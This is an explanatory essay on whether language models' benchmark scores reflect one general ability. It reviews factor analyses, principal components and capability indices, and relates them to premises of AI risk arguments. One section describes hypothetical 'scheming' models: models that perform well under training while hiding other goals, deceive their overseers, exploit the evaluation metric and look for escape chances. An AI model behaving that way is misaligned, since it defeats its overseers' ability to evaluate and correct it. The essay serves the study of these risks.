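# Low-dimensional structure in language model capabilities and the correlation of AI risk premises

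## The risk premises and the statistics used to test them

Developers compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. A few statistical variables, often just one, account for most of the differences between models in a large table of scores. Some researchers interpret that one variable as a general ability, much as many psychologists have with human test results.

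The pattern bears on arguments that advanced AI is dangerous because a system could behave well while people are checking it and pursue something else once it can get away with it. Such a system needs several skills at once, and a sceptic can reply that each extra requirement makes the scenario less likely. How much less likely depends on how strongly the requirements are correlated. Three premises with a probability of 50% each have a 12.5% chance of all being true if they are independent, but a 50% chance if they are always either all true or all false.

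### Exploiting a measure on purpose

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who has a goal, can observe only an imperfect metric for it, and selects whatever scores high on that metric. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection destroys the link between the metric and the goal.

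Several mechanisms can cause this collapse without an adversary. High scores partly reflect luck, so selecting for them also selects for noise (regressional Goodhart). A relationship that held for ordinary cases may fail for extreme ones (extremal Goodhart). The regulator's own intervention may weaken the relationship, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skills and scores on two tests then become less correlated (causal Goodhart). In adversarial Goodhart, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse.

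In the case that matters most here, the agent acts knowing which metric the regulator will use. Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of it, in which R marks the regulator and A the agent:

metric(R) = goal(R) + X
metric(A) = goal(A) × X

X raises the regulator's metric without serving the regulator's goal. In AI training, it might be how polished an answer looks. The agent favours situations in which goal(A) × X is large. If X averages zero, then across all situations the size of that product doesn't indicate whether the agent is getting what it wants. But the regulator keeps only the situations with a high metric(R), where X is mostly positive, so among those a high product goes with a high goal(A).

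*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a commentary on an earlier version of this scheme, objected that the "adversarial" category was too broad and that its definition mentions agents, while the regressional and extremal definitions are statistical. Its author has largely dropped the objection about agents, but the risk argument depends on that part of the definition. A definition that requires an agent to know something cannot apply to a system without the relevant abilities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when training pushes hard on an imperfect automatic grader. It said its results were not expected to capture adversarial effects, because the models of the time were not powerful enough to carry out adversarial strategies, and that the results might break down once models were.

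### The skills and the motives

Knowledge of the metric is the only skill that the definition names, and sometimes it is enough. In the (possibly legendary) story of colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, and they needed no great insight into the officials who paid. An AI system in training faces overseers who inspect its work, set traps for it and change the metric when they notice something wrong. To exploit the metric against that kind of opposition it needs more, which gives the argument three capability premises, meaning premises which state that a system has a certain skill:

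- The system knows what it is and what circumstances it is in, including the fact that people are training or testing it. The usual name for this is situational awareness.
- The system understands its judges well enough to predict what they will notice, reward and believe.
- The system can plan strategically over many steps, and can accept a cost now for a gain later.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the most detailed treatment of a system that would use these skills against its overseers. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs, and lists three prerequisites. The model must have situational awareness. It must have beyond-episode goals, meaning that it cares about consequences later than those the training signal responds to. And it must believe that earning reward now will serve those goals by giving it,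 or other AIs, more power.

Only situational awareness is purely a skill. A beyond-episode goal is a motive, and a model could score perfectly on every benchmark without having one. A model's belief that scheming would advance its goals is partly a matter of skill, since the model has to work out how to reach a distant goal. But whether the belief is correct depends on facts about training, such as whether performing well would stop training from changing the model's goals. Carlsmith is far from sure that it would.

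Carlsmith's list does not name the other two capability premises, planning and understanding of the judges. He assumes planning in the background, since the models he discusses make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a picture of the world. He suggests that scheming may demand a higher grade of goal-directedness than the training tasks do, and gives the example of AlphaStar, a system trained to play StarCraft that adapts flexibly within the game but is brittle in other ways. Understanding of the judges is relevant to his discussion of the demands of deception, because a schemer has to keep a false story consistent and distinguish real chances to escape from traps. He compares this to the party game Werewolf, where the deceiver must work out how an honest player would reason while also pursuing a different goal.

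Carlsmith's headline estimate is a probability of roughly 25% that a model will be a schemer, given that it is coherently goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than human level. This condition already includes two of the capability premises. To get an unconditional figure, one has to multiply by the probability that the condition holds, which depends heavily on whether the skills are independent. Carlsmith says that scheming feels like a specific and "conjunctive" story, yet seems more plausible when one vividly imagines a model that knows what is going on and coherently pursues some goal. A general ability behind all the skills would partly explain the second reaction, but it would not by itself make the motive more likely.

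### From a table of scores to principal components

Researchers who test whether models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others start with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. Krakauer (2026) assembled such a table for 39 models and 14 benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Developers rarely report every benchmark, so 58% of the cells are empty. Nineteen of the models have complete scores on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

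Benchmarks differ in difficulty and spread, so the analyst first standardises each benchmark's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. The correlation between two benchmarks, written r, is the average product of their standardised scores. It is 1 if every model has the same standardised score on both benchmarks, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and negative if models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. When every pair of benchmarks has a positive correlation, the pattern is called a positive manifold, which Charles Spearman described for human tests in 1904.

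Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses the table into weighted sums of its columns, called principal components. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most across the models, given that the squared weights must add up to one. Without that constraint, scaling up the weights would always increase the variance. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variance, and later components follow the same pattern.

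The variance of a component is its eigenvalue. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so K tests have a total variance of K, and a component's share is its eigenvalue divided by K. On the five-benchmark table, Krakauer found a first eigenvalue of 4.50, or 90% of the variance. All five weights were between 0.44 and 0.46, so the component is very nearly a plain average of the five scores.

The loading of a test is its correlation with the component, which equals the weight multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue, or about 0.95 here. Krakauer uses "loading" for the weights themselves, which is common, so the two numbers are easy to confuse when comparing papers.

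### The factor model

PCA redescribes the scores. A factor model makes a claim about where they come from. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic form:

x = Lf + e

For a single language model, x is the list of its test scores, f is a shorter list of underlying abilities (the factors) that are not observed directly, L is the grid of loadings, and e is the error, the part of each score that the factors do not explain. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher estimates all the loadings from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand that certain tests do not depend on certain factors, sets those loadings to zero, and checks whether the restricted model still fits.

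The standard model also assumes local independence, meaning that the tests are uncorrelated once the factors are held fixed. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests must then equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If the observed correlation is much higher, the tests share something besides that factor.

PCA has no counterpart to the error term e. As Kearns points out, treating the first few components as abilities assumes that the error is zero, but benchmarks have plenty of error. The wording of a prompt or the required answer format can change a score even when the ability being tested is the same. A factor model can assign these effects to e, whereas in PCA they affect the components.

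In a bifactor model, each test depends on one general factor, which affects every test, and on one group factor, which affects only tests of the same kind. Suppose that every test has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor and 0.4 on its group factor, and that the factors are uncorrelated. Two mathematics tests then correlate at 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80. A mathematics test and a reading test share only the general factor, so they correlate at 0.8² = 0.64. The strength of the general factor can therefore be inferred from correlations between tests of different kinds, and that of the group factors from the additional correlation between tests of the same kind.

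Kearns describes a 2024 study of 591 language models in which Ilić and Gignac settled on a general factor, with an average loading of 0.81 across all the tests, plus a group factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, which is 0.81 squared. With this kind of structure, an ability such as social understanding might depend mostly on its own group factor and could then lag behind even though the general factor is large, which would be a problem for the risk argument.

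### How many factors to keep

Any table yields as many components as it has tests, and chance alone makes some larger than others. The Kaiser criterion keeps every component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, meaning that it explains more variance than a single test. Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, is stricter and keeps a component only if it is larger than random data would give. To simulate random data, the analyst shuffles each column separately, which destroys the correlations but preserves each test's spread of scores, then recomputes the eigenvalues and repeats this thousands of times.

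Krakauer ran 10,000 such shuffles on a table of six benchmarks and only nine models. The table's second eigenvalue, 1.49, passed the Kaiser criterion but failed parallel analysis because it was below 1.92, the 95th percentile for shuffled data. The first eigenvalue, 3.73, exceeded its threshold of 2.91.

The threshold of 2.91 out of 6 is almost half the variance. With so few models, pure noise will produce a "general factor" at least that large about one time in twenty. A real second ability can also easily fall below the threshold when the table is this small.

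### Why a large first component is weak evidence of a single cause

Suppose that K tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value r. The first component then gives them equal weights, each 1/√K. The sum of the K standardised scores has variance K + K(K − 1)r: one unit for each test, plus r for each ordered pair. Dividing by K, because of the weights, gives an eigenvalue of 1 + (K − 1)r, and the component's share of the variance is

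(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

For ten tests that correlate with each other at r = 0.72, the first component explains (1 + 9 × 0.72)/10, or about 75%, of the differences between models. Reporting that 75% therefore gives the same information as reporting that the ten tests correlate at 0.72 on average.

In a one-factor model of the same ten tests, the factor would account for 72% of the variance. The PCA figure is three points higher because PCA has no error term, so its first component includes some test-specific variance. The gap widens with fewer tests. For four tests correlated at r = 0.43, the first component accounts for 57% of the variance and the factor for 43%.

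When the correlations are unequal, putting their average into the formula gives a minimum, because PCA can then find weights that do better than equal ones. Krakauer reports both quantities for four benchmarks in successive periods, so it is possible to check:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share from the formula | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
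| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 93% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

The first three rows agree to within rounding. In the last row, the correlations were presumably more uneven, but four models are too few for the number to be reliable.

High correlations do not require a single cause either. If there are a thousand small, independent abilities and each test draws on 720 of them at random, any two tests will share about 518, which gives a correlation of about 518/720, or 0.72. Ten such tests produce the 75% component from the example above, even though nothing in the setup corresponds to general ability. PCA can establish only what Krakauer calls psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, and not psychological *g*, a real capacity that explains it.

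The cause of the correlations matters when anyone extends the result to a skill that the benchmarks don't measure. It may not matter for the sceptic's multiplication, since premises that rise together should not be treated as independent, whatever makes them rise. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, science and code. None measures whether a model knows that it is being tested, understands the people who grade it, or can carry out a long plan against opposition. If a single capacity drives the scores, there is some reason to expect those skills to rise with it. If the correlations come from overlap among many small abilities, that expectation depends on how many of those abilities the untested skills share.

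## The view that one general ability explains most differences between models

The simplest explanation for correlated benchmark scores is that language models differ mainly in one general ability, which every benchmark measures along with some specialised skill and some noise. On this view, a model that gets better at mathematics and programming should also get better at skills that nobody trained or measured, including the three in the risk argument. Since 2023 several groups have looked for a general factor using different models, tests and statistical methods, and most have found a large one.

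### From "intelligence" to "ability"

In 2023 David Ilić, an independent researcher, analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table for which the company Hugging Face tested freely downloadable models on the same benchmarks. He found that a single factor, which he took to be general intelligence, explained 85% of performance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports this result in its review of earlier work.

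A leaderboard of this kind contains many near-copies, because anyone can adjust an existing model slightly and submit it again. Near-copies can inflate correlations: if a table held fifty versions of one strong model and fifty of one weak model, almost every pair of benchmarks would correlate strongly, even though the table represented only two distinct models. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, the 2024 revision of this work, Ilić and Gignac therefore started with 3,862 models and removed those that looked redundant in a cluster analysis or had similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). That left 591 models. Two looser filters, which kept 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

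The twelve tests were meant to cover four abilities from the theory of human intelligence: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. Nine came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about school and professional subjects. All the tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, whereas human cognitive tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics section, so a low correlation here is weak evidence that two tests need different abilities.

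Ilić and Gignac expected to find four group factors under a general one. That model failed because it gave two of the factors negative variances, which are impossible. A model with only a general factor also fitted badly. They settled on a bifactor model in which the general factor accounts for about 66% of the variance. It needed only one group factor, which combines knowledge and reading, and three extra correlations between pairs of similar tests.

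The tests and the sample had both changed, so the drop from 85% to 66% does not mean that the factor had become weaker. Such figures also depend on the method. With twelve tests and an average correlation of 0.73, the formula for the first principal component gives at least 75%, nine points more than the bifactor model gave for the same data.

The correlations may be higher than in humans partly because the tests are less noisy. People get tired and distracted, and they couldn't sit a test as long as the longest one here, which has about 10,000 questions. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still above the human range.

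By 2024 the paper no longer called the factor general intelligence. Gignac, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, had argued with a co-author that intelligence is the capacity to complete *novel* tasks. Language models train on an enormous amount of text, some of which may closely resemble the test questions, so a high score could reflect what a model has learnt, as a school exam score does. Gignac called this "artificial achievement". Ilić and Gignac use the broader name "artificial general ability" and leave open whether they measured intelligence or achievement. They were also cautious because none of the tests involved spatial reasoning, an important part of human test batteries.

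This distinction matters for the risk argument because achievement carries over to a new skill only as far as the training covered something similar. A model could learn from its training text what language models are and how companies test them, so achievement might be enough for some kinds of situational awareness. Planning against overseers who respond in unfamiliar ways seems more like a novel task.

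### Predicting performance on other tasks

If benchmark scores reflect a general ability, they should predict performance on tasks not used to measure it. To test this, Ruan and colleagues scored 77 base models on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. Base models have learnt to continue text but have had no further training as assistants.

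The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance and was a weighted average of all the benchmark scores, so Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together the three explained about 97% of the variance. Within each family of models trained with the same recipe, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

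To predict a new task, they gave each model a score on each of the three components, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and fitted this formula to the weaker models:

accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

The β values measure how much the task depends on each component, and α sets how easy the task is overall. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when x is 0, where it is steepest, and levels off near 0 for very negative x and near 1 for very positive x. The full formula has one more scaling factor, which came out as 1 in most experiments. The researchers then applied the fitted formula to stronger models.

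Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the formula to 47 models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which earlier researchers had called "emergent" because models seemed to go abruptly from failure to success as they grew. The formula predicted the strong models' success from weak models that performed only slightly better than chance, and it was much more accurate than predictions from computing power. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model in the fitting set.

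The result most relevant to the risk argument concerns agents, which are models that complete tasks by taking actions over many rounds. Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to weaker assistant models on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. The formula accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on both and Claude 2's score on AgentBench, though both models were well ahead of every model used for fitting. Scores on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks therefore contained most of the information needed to predict performance on many-step tasks.

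But these predictions used three components, because three worked better than one in most of the experiments, and the agent predictions gave a lot of weight to programming. They are good evidence that a few abilities explain performance on a great many tasks, but weaker evidence that a single ability does. Burnell and colleagues had already extracted three factors from another set of benchmarks in 2023. The method also needs some models' scores on the new test, because the β values are fitted to those scores.

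### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point and units are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful.

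The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same test. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score zero on a set of research-level mathematics problems, and two recent models might both get nearly everything right on an old common-sense test, so no single benchmark can cover the whole range. Their formula is

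score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here m is a model and b is a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply scores rise as capability increases. If capability equals difficulty, the quantity in brackets is zero and the predicted score is 50%.

Capabilities and difficulties have to be estimated together, and the formula would fit equally well if every C and D rose by the same amount, or if they all doubled while the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula then predicts WinoGrande scores of σ(1.60), or 83%, for GPT-4 and σ(2.65), or 93%, for GPT-5. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 should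 score 50% and GPT-4 should score σ(3 × (1.60 − 2.65)), or about 4%. The same difference in capability therefore produces a gap of ten points on the easy test and 46 points on the hard one.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about a fifth, but the formula estimates just two numbers for each benchmark and one for each model. A model's missing scores don't matter much as long as it shares some benchmarks with other models. The index currently requires at least four benchmarks per model.

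The fit cannot establish that there is only one ability, because the formula assumes it. Ho and colleagues say that a single number does not fully describe what a model can do. Using one number loses a moderate amount of information. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. The errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that asks where a photograph was taken, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Epoch has found a second component with a similar pattern.

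Ho and colleagues also compared their combined capability scores with time horizons, which the evaluation group METR estimates from how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. A straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85, meaning that it accounted for 85% of the variation. For the 18 individual benchmarks on which they could run the same check, the median R² was 0.62. The combined score predicted the length of tasks models could handle better than a typical single benchmark did, as one would expect if each benchmark measures the same ability with different noise.

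Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks directly, using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models on each benchmark. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. (Epoch gives the number as 17 in one place and 15 in another.) Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

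Those two medians give a rough estimate of how much variance each type of factor explains. In the bifactor arithmetic from the previous section, tests of different kinds share only the general factor, so it would account for about 68% of the variance. Group factors would account for the additional correlation within a category, which is 0.79 − 0.68, or 11% of the variance. The remaining 21% would be noise and skills specific to one benchmark. The estimate for the general factor is close to the 66% that Ilić and Gignac found with different tests and mostly different models.

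Epoch warns that some of the correlation comes from comparing models of very different ages. The METR data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will rank those two the same way. Benchmarks may agree much less when they compare only models from a single year.

### New tests of old abilities

Most benchmarks were written to measure something useful or difficult, and many resemble school exams. If a general factor also appeared in tests designed for another purpose, it would be harder to dismiss as a product of similar questions. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) first ran a factor analysis of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

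They then built a new benchmark, NeuroCognition, from three tests that psychologists use on people:

- Raven's Progressive Matrices show a grid of patterns with one missing, and the model has to work out the rule and supply the missing pattern.
- A spatial working memory test hides tokens in boxes, and the model has to find them without searching a box where no token can be.
- The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test asks the model to sort cards by a rule that it must infer from feedback, and the rule changes without warning.

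Across ten models, combined NeuroCognition scores correlated at 0.86 with average scores on eleven standard benchmarks. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.97, so the correlation is clearly positive but its strength is uncertain. It still supports the single-ability view, because NeuroCognition's box-searching and card-sorting tasks have little obvious overlap with science questions.

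Results on individual tests fit this view less well. Scores on the image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. They correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract puzzles, though only six models had scores on both. Models generally did worse with images than with text, while the people who took the working memory test did about equally well with either. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on a version of that test with images alone and 0.99 when a text description accompanied the same images. A strong model can evidently have the reasoning ability a task requires and still fail because it cannot interpret the images.

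Haznitrama and colleagues also paired two of the new tests with existing benchmarks that they thought required the same skill. Spatial working memory correlated at 0.43 with a test of reading long passages, and card sorting at 0.24 with a test of switching between tasks. Neither correlation was statistically significant. With so few models, the low correlations could be due to chance, but it would be risky to infer from the combined score's correlation of 0.86 that any particular new test correlates as strongly with the general factor.

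### Six structures compared

Studies that start from total scores can't show whether the questions within a benchmark measure the same ability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used 4,287 models' answers to individual questions, or items, on a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover broad knowledge, graduate-level science, competition mathematics, following instructions, a mixture of hard reasoning tasks, and "soft reasoning" about problems such as murder mysteries.

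The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 items, too many to analyse at once, so Hardy and colleagues drew a small random set from each benchmark and fitted six competing factor models to the same items. They repeated this 400 times, so a conclusion that depended on a few unusual questions would not hold up across the samples.

They judged the models in several ways. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a model reproduces the correlations between items than a model with no correlations at all, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) measures the typical gap between predicted and observed correlations, and should be no more than 0.08. The third measure, AUC, concerns answers kept out of the fitting. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly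 chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the medians:

| Structure | What it assumes | CFI | SRMR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark measures an ability unrelated to the others | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | One ability explains everything the items share | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability affects items only through benchmark abilities | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
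| Correlated factors | Each benchmark has its own ability, and these may correlate | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | Each item depends on a general ability and a separate benchmark ability | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the benchmark abilities may correlate | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

Independent factors do very badly on the first two measures, which rules out the idea that each benchmark tests an unrelated skill. They still predict held-out answers well, because a language model's answers to other mathematics problems largely predict whether it will solve a given one. The correlated bifactor model reproduces the correlations best but predicts new answers poorly, a sign that it has fitted noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor model because it does well on both. It also fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in every repetition.

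None of the six models reaches the usual thresholds for CFI or SRMR. Hardy and colleagues reply that statisticians calibrated such thresholds on a few hundred people and fewer than 30 items, and that the bifactor model passes another measure of fit. This is a fair defence of choosing the bifactor model over the other models, but it doesn't show that the model is close to the truth.

Two other results favour a strong general factor. Hardy and colleagues shuffled the items between benchmarks, so that a mathematics question might count as a science question, and refitted both factor models. The CFI of the independent-factors model fell by 0.23, but that of the bifactor model fell by only about 0.05. Most of the bifactor model's good fit therefore came from the general factor, which doesn't depend on the benchmark labels. They also estimated how reliably the sampled items measured each factor.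 Reliability was 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for the factor specific to instruction following, 0.62 for the one specific to mathematics, and below 0.3 for the other four. A few items from those four benchmarks are therefore a poor measure of how language models differ once the general factor is removed.

The general factor also rises steadily with size. To estimate how steadily, Hardy and colleagues controlled for who had submitted each model and what kind of further training it had received. For every tenfold increase in parameters, the general factor rose by 1.05 units on its own scale. They measure the stability of such a slope as

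R = β² / (β² + τ²)

where β is the slope and τ² is how much the slope varies between repetitions. R was 0.97 for the general factor, which means that the slope typically varied by only about 0.18 around its value of 1.05. Among the benchmark factors, only broad knowledge grew much with size, at 0.52 per tenfold increase, and its slope was less stable. The other five had slopes between −0.08 and 0.13. Bigger models did better on those benchmarks almost entirely because they had more of the general factor. These are correlations among models that people happened to submit, so they don't prove that adding parameters causes the improvement.

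Further training could change a specific skill without raising the general factor. Models that used a chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation, scored much higher on the instruction-following factor, slightly lower on the general factor, and lower on the soft-reasoning factor. A developer might therefore be able to make a model unusually good or bad at one skill, even if general ability explains most of the differences that arise when developers aren't trying to do this.

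The most serious warning in *AI Cartography* is that items stayed correlated after every structure was fitted, so local independence was false for all six models. To find out where it failed, Hardy and colleagues calculated how much extra correlation each pair of items would need for the model to match the data. The models consistently underestimated how strongly items in different benchmarks were related.

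The benchmarks have even more in common than the general factor captures, but this supports the single-ability view only if what they share is an ability, and it may not be. Hardy and colleagues give the example of a habit that affects many items at once, such as how well a model follows the required answer format. A habit that affects only some items leaves extra correlations between them, but the general factor absorbs a habit that affects every item, so checking for leftover correlations would not reveal it. Bifactor models are known to exaggerate general factors in this way in human data, but nobody has established whether they do so for language models.

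The estimates are also least dependable for the best models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% did. Arguments about catastrophe mostly concern the most capable systems, and a general factor that ranks thousands of models well may still be a poor guide to which of two leading models is better at a given task.

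### What the view predicts for an untested skill

The single-ability view predicts that models with high general scores will do better on a skill nobody has measured, that larger models will tend to do better on it, and that most of this improvement will come without training aimed at the skill. The prediction is more certain when the skill has a higher loading on the general factor. Suppose the loading is 0.81, the average that Ilić and Gignac found, and a model is two standard deviations above average on the general factor. The model's expected score on the new skill is 0.81 × 2, or 1.62 standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that it scores below average is only about 0.3%. With a loading of 0.5, the chance would be 12%.

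Nobody knows the loading in advance. Tests of very different things have usually had high loadings, and general scores predicted performance on agent tasks, which supports assuming a high one. But researchers chose most of those tests from a fairly narrow range, and scores on the image version of Raven's matrices hardly correlated with the general scores. Ilić and Gignac note that they did not test awareness, and none of the benchmarks in these studies was designed to measure whether a model detects that it is being evaluated.

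Even a high loading shows only how models compare with one another, whereas a capability premise requires a system to be good enough at a task. The best model at deceiving its overseers might still be bad at it. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, a model's score depends on its capability, which is known, and on the test's difficulty and slope, which are not known for a new test. If the slope is 2, GPT-5 would score 96% on a test with a difficulty of 1 and 6% on one with a difficulty of 4.

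If the view is right, a few results can remove most of this uncertainty. Suppose GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, scores 10% on a test of a previously untested skill, and OpenAI's o1, with a capability of 2.28, scores 40%. Only a slope of about 2.6 and a difficulty of about 2.4 fit both results, so GPT-5, at 2.65, should score about 64%. If it scored 15% or 95% instead, and noise could not explain the gap, the skill would have to depend on something other than general ability.

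## The view that models have several separate abilities and uneven profiles

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three abilities instead of one in the earliest factor analysis of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They concluded that models' capabilities are "not monolithic". If that is right, a model could be excellent at mathematics and still be poor at predicting what its overseers will notice.

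Some of the evidence for this view concerns how models differ from one another. The rest concerns a separate question, how uneven a single model's skills are.

### Three factors in 29 models

Burnell and colleagues took their scores from HELM, a public collection of tests. They used 27 tasks and 29 models from 2020 to early 2023, including several sizes of GPT-3 and of InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Scores on pairs of tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, well below the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac later found.

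A method that balances fit against simplicity picked three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance. The researchers named the factors after the tasks with the highest loadings. Comprehension covers summarising articles and answering questions about a passage, and reasoning covers mathematics problems and pattern-matching puzzles. Language modelling is the skill of predicting the next word of ordinary text, such as tweets. Unlike the factors in a standard bifactor model, these could correlate with one another:

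| Pair of factors | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.19 to 0.73 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.68 |
| Reasoning and language modelling | 0.22 | −0.14 to 0.53 |

The intervals are wide, and the three correlations are consistent with a general ability underlying the three factors. Suppose comprehension had a loading of 1.00 on that ability, reasoning 0.51 and language modelling 0.43. Multiplying the loadings in pairs gives the observed correlations of 0.51, 0.43 and 0.22. The general ability would then be identical to comprehension, and it would account for only about a quarter of the variance in reasoning (0.51²).

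The link with instruction training is better evidence of separate abilities. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (r = 0.44) but worse at language modelling (r = −0.50), and a single ability can't go up and down at once. Burnell and colleagues say the lower language modelling scores make sense because this training moves a model away from its original objective of predicting text.

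The main problem is the sample of 29 models. The three-factor model had a CFI of 0.70, far below the usual 0.95 threshold for good fit. A Bayesian analysis, which is more reliable with small samples, also gave three factors, but it used the same models. The two largest InstructGPT models scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two scores account for 78% of the variance in reasoning, so the factor mostly reflects the difference between two closely related OpenAI models and the other 27.

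### Eight skills in 60 models

A larger table gave more factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, which they call skills:

- general language understanding
- fine-grained entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and bias
- comprehension of long documents
- following instructions truthfully
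- specialist knowledge
- social and ethical judgement
- precision
- graduate-level reasoning

The eight skills are uncorrelated because the method assumes it, so their lack of correlation is no evidence against a general factor. A factor analysis determines the loadings only up to a rotation, which means the same correlations can look like one general ability or several separate ones. Suppose verbal tests have loadings of 0.7 on a general factor and 0.4 on a second factor, while mathematics tests have loadings of 0.7 and −0.4. Two verbal tests then correlate at 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65, and a verbal test correlates with a mathematics test at 0.7² − 0.4² = 0.33. If the analyst rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the verbal tests have loadings of 0.78 and 0.21, and the mathematics tests have 0.21 and 0.78. The correlations are unchanged, but the factors now look like a verbal ability and a mathematical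 ability, with no general factor.

The number eight is also uncertain. Maimon and colleagues chose it with the Kaiser criterion and a rule that the factors should explain 85% of the variance. For a table of K tests and n models, pure noise would produce a largest eigenvalue of roughly (1 + √(K/n))². With 44 tasks and 60 models that is about 3.4, so the Kaiser threshold of 1 could easily retain factors that reflect only noise. Some of the skills are also weakly defined. For example, the highest loading on social and ethical judgement is 0.38, for a task of recognising toxic comments.

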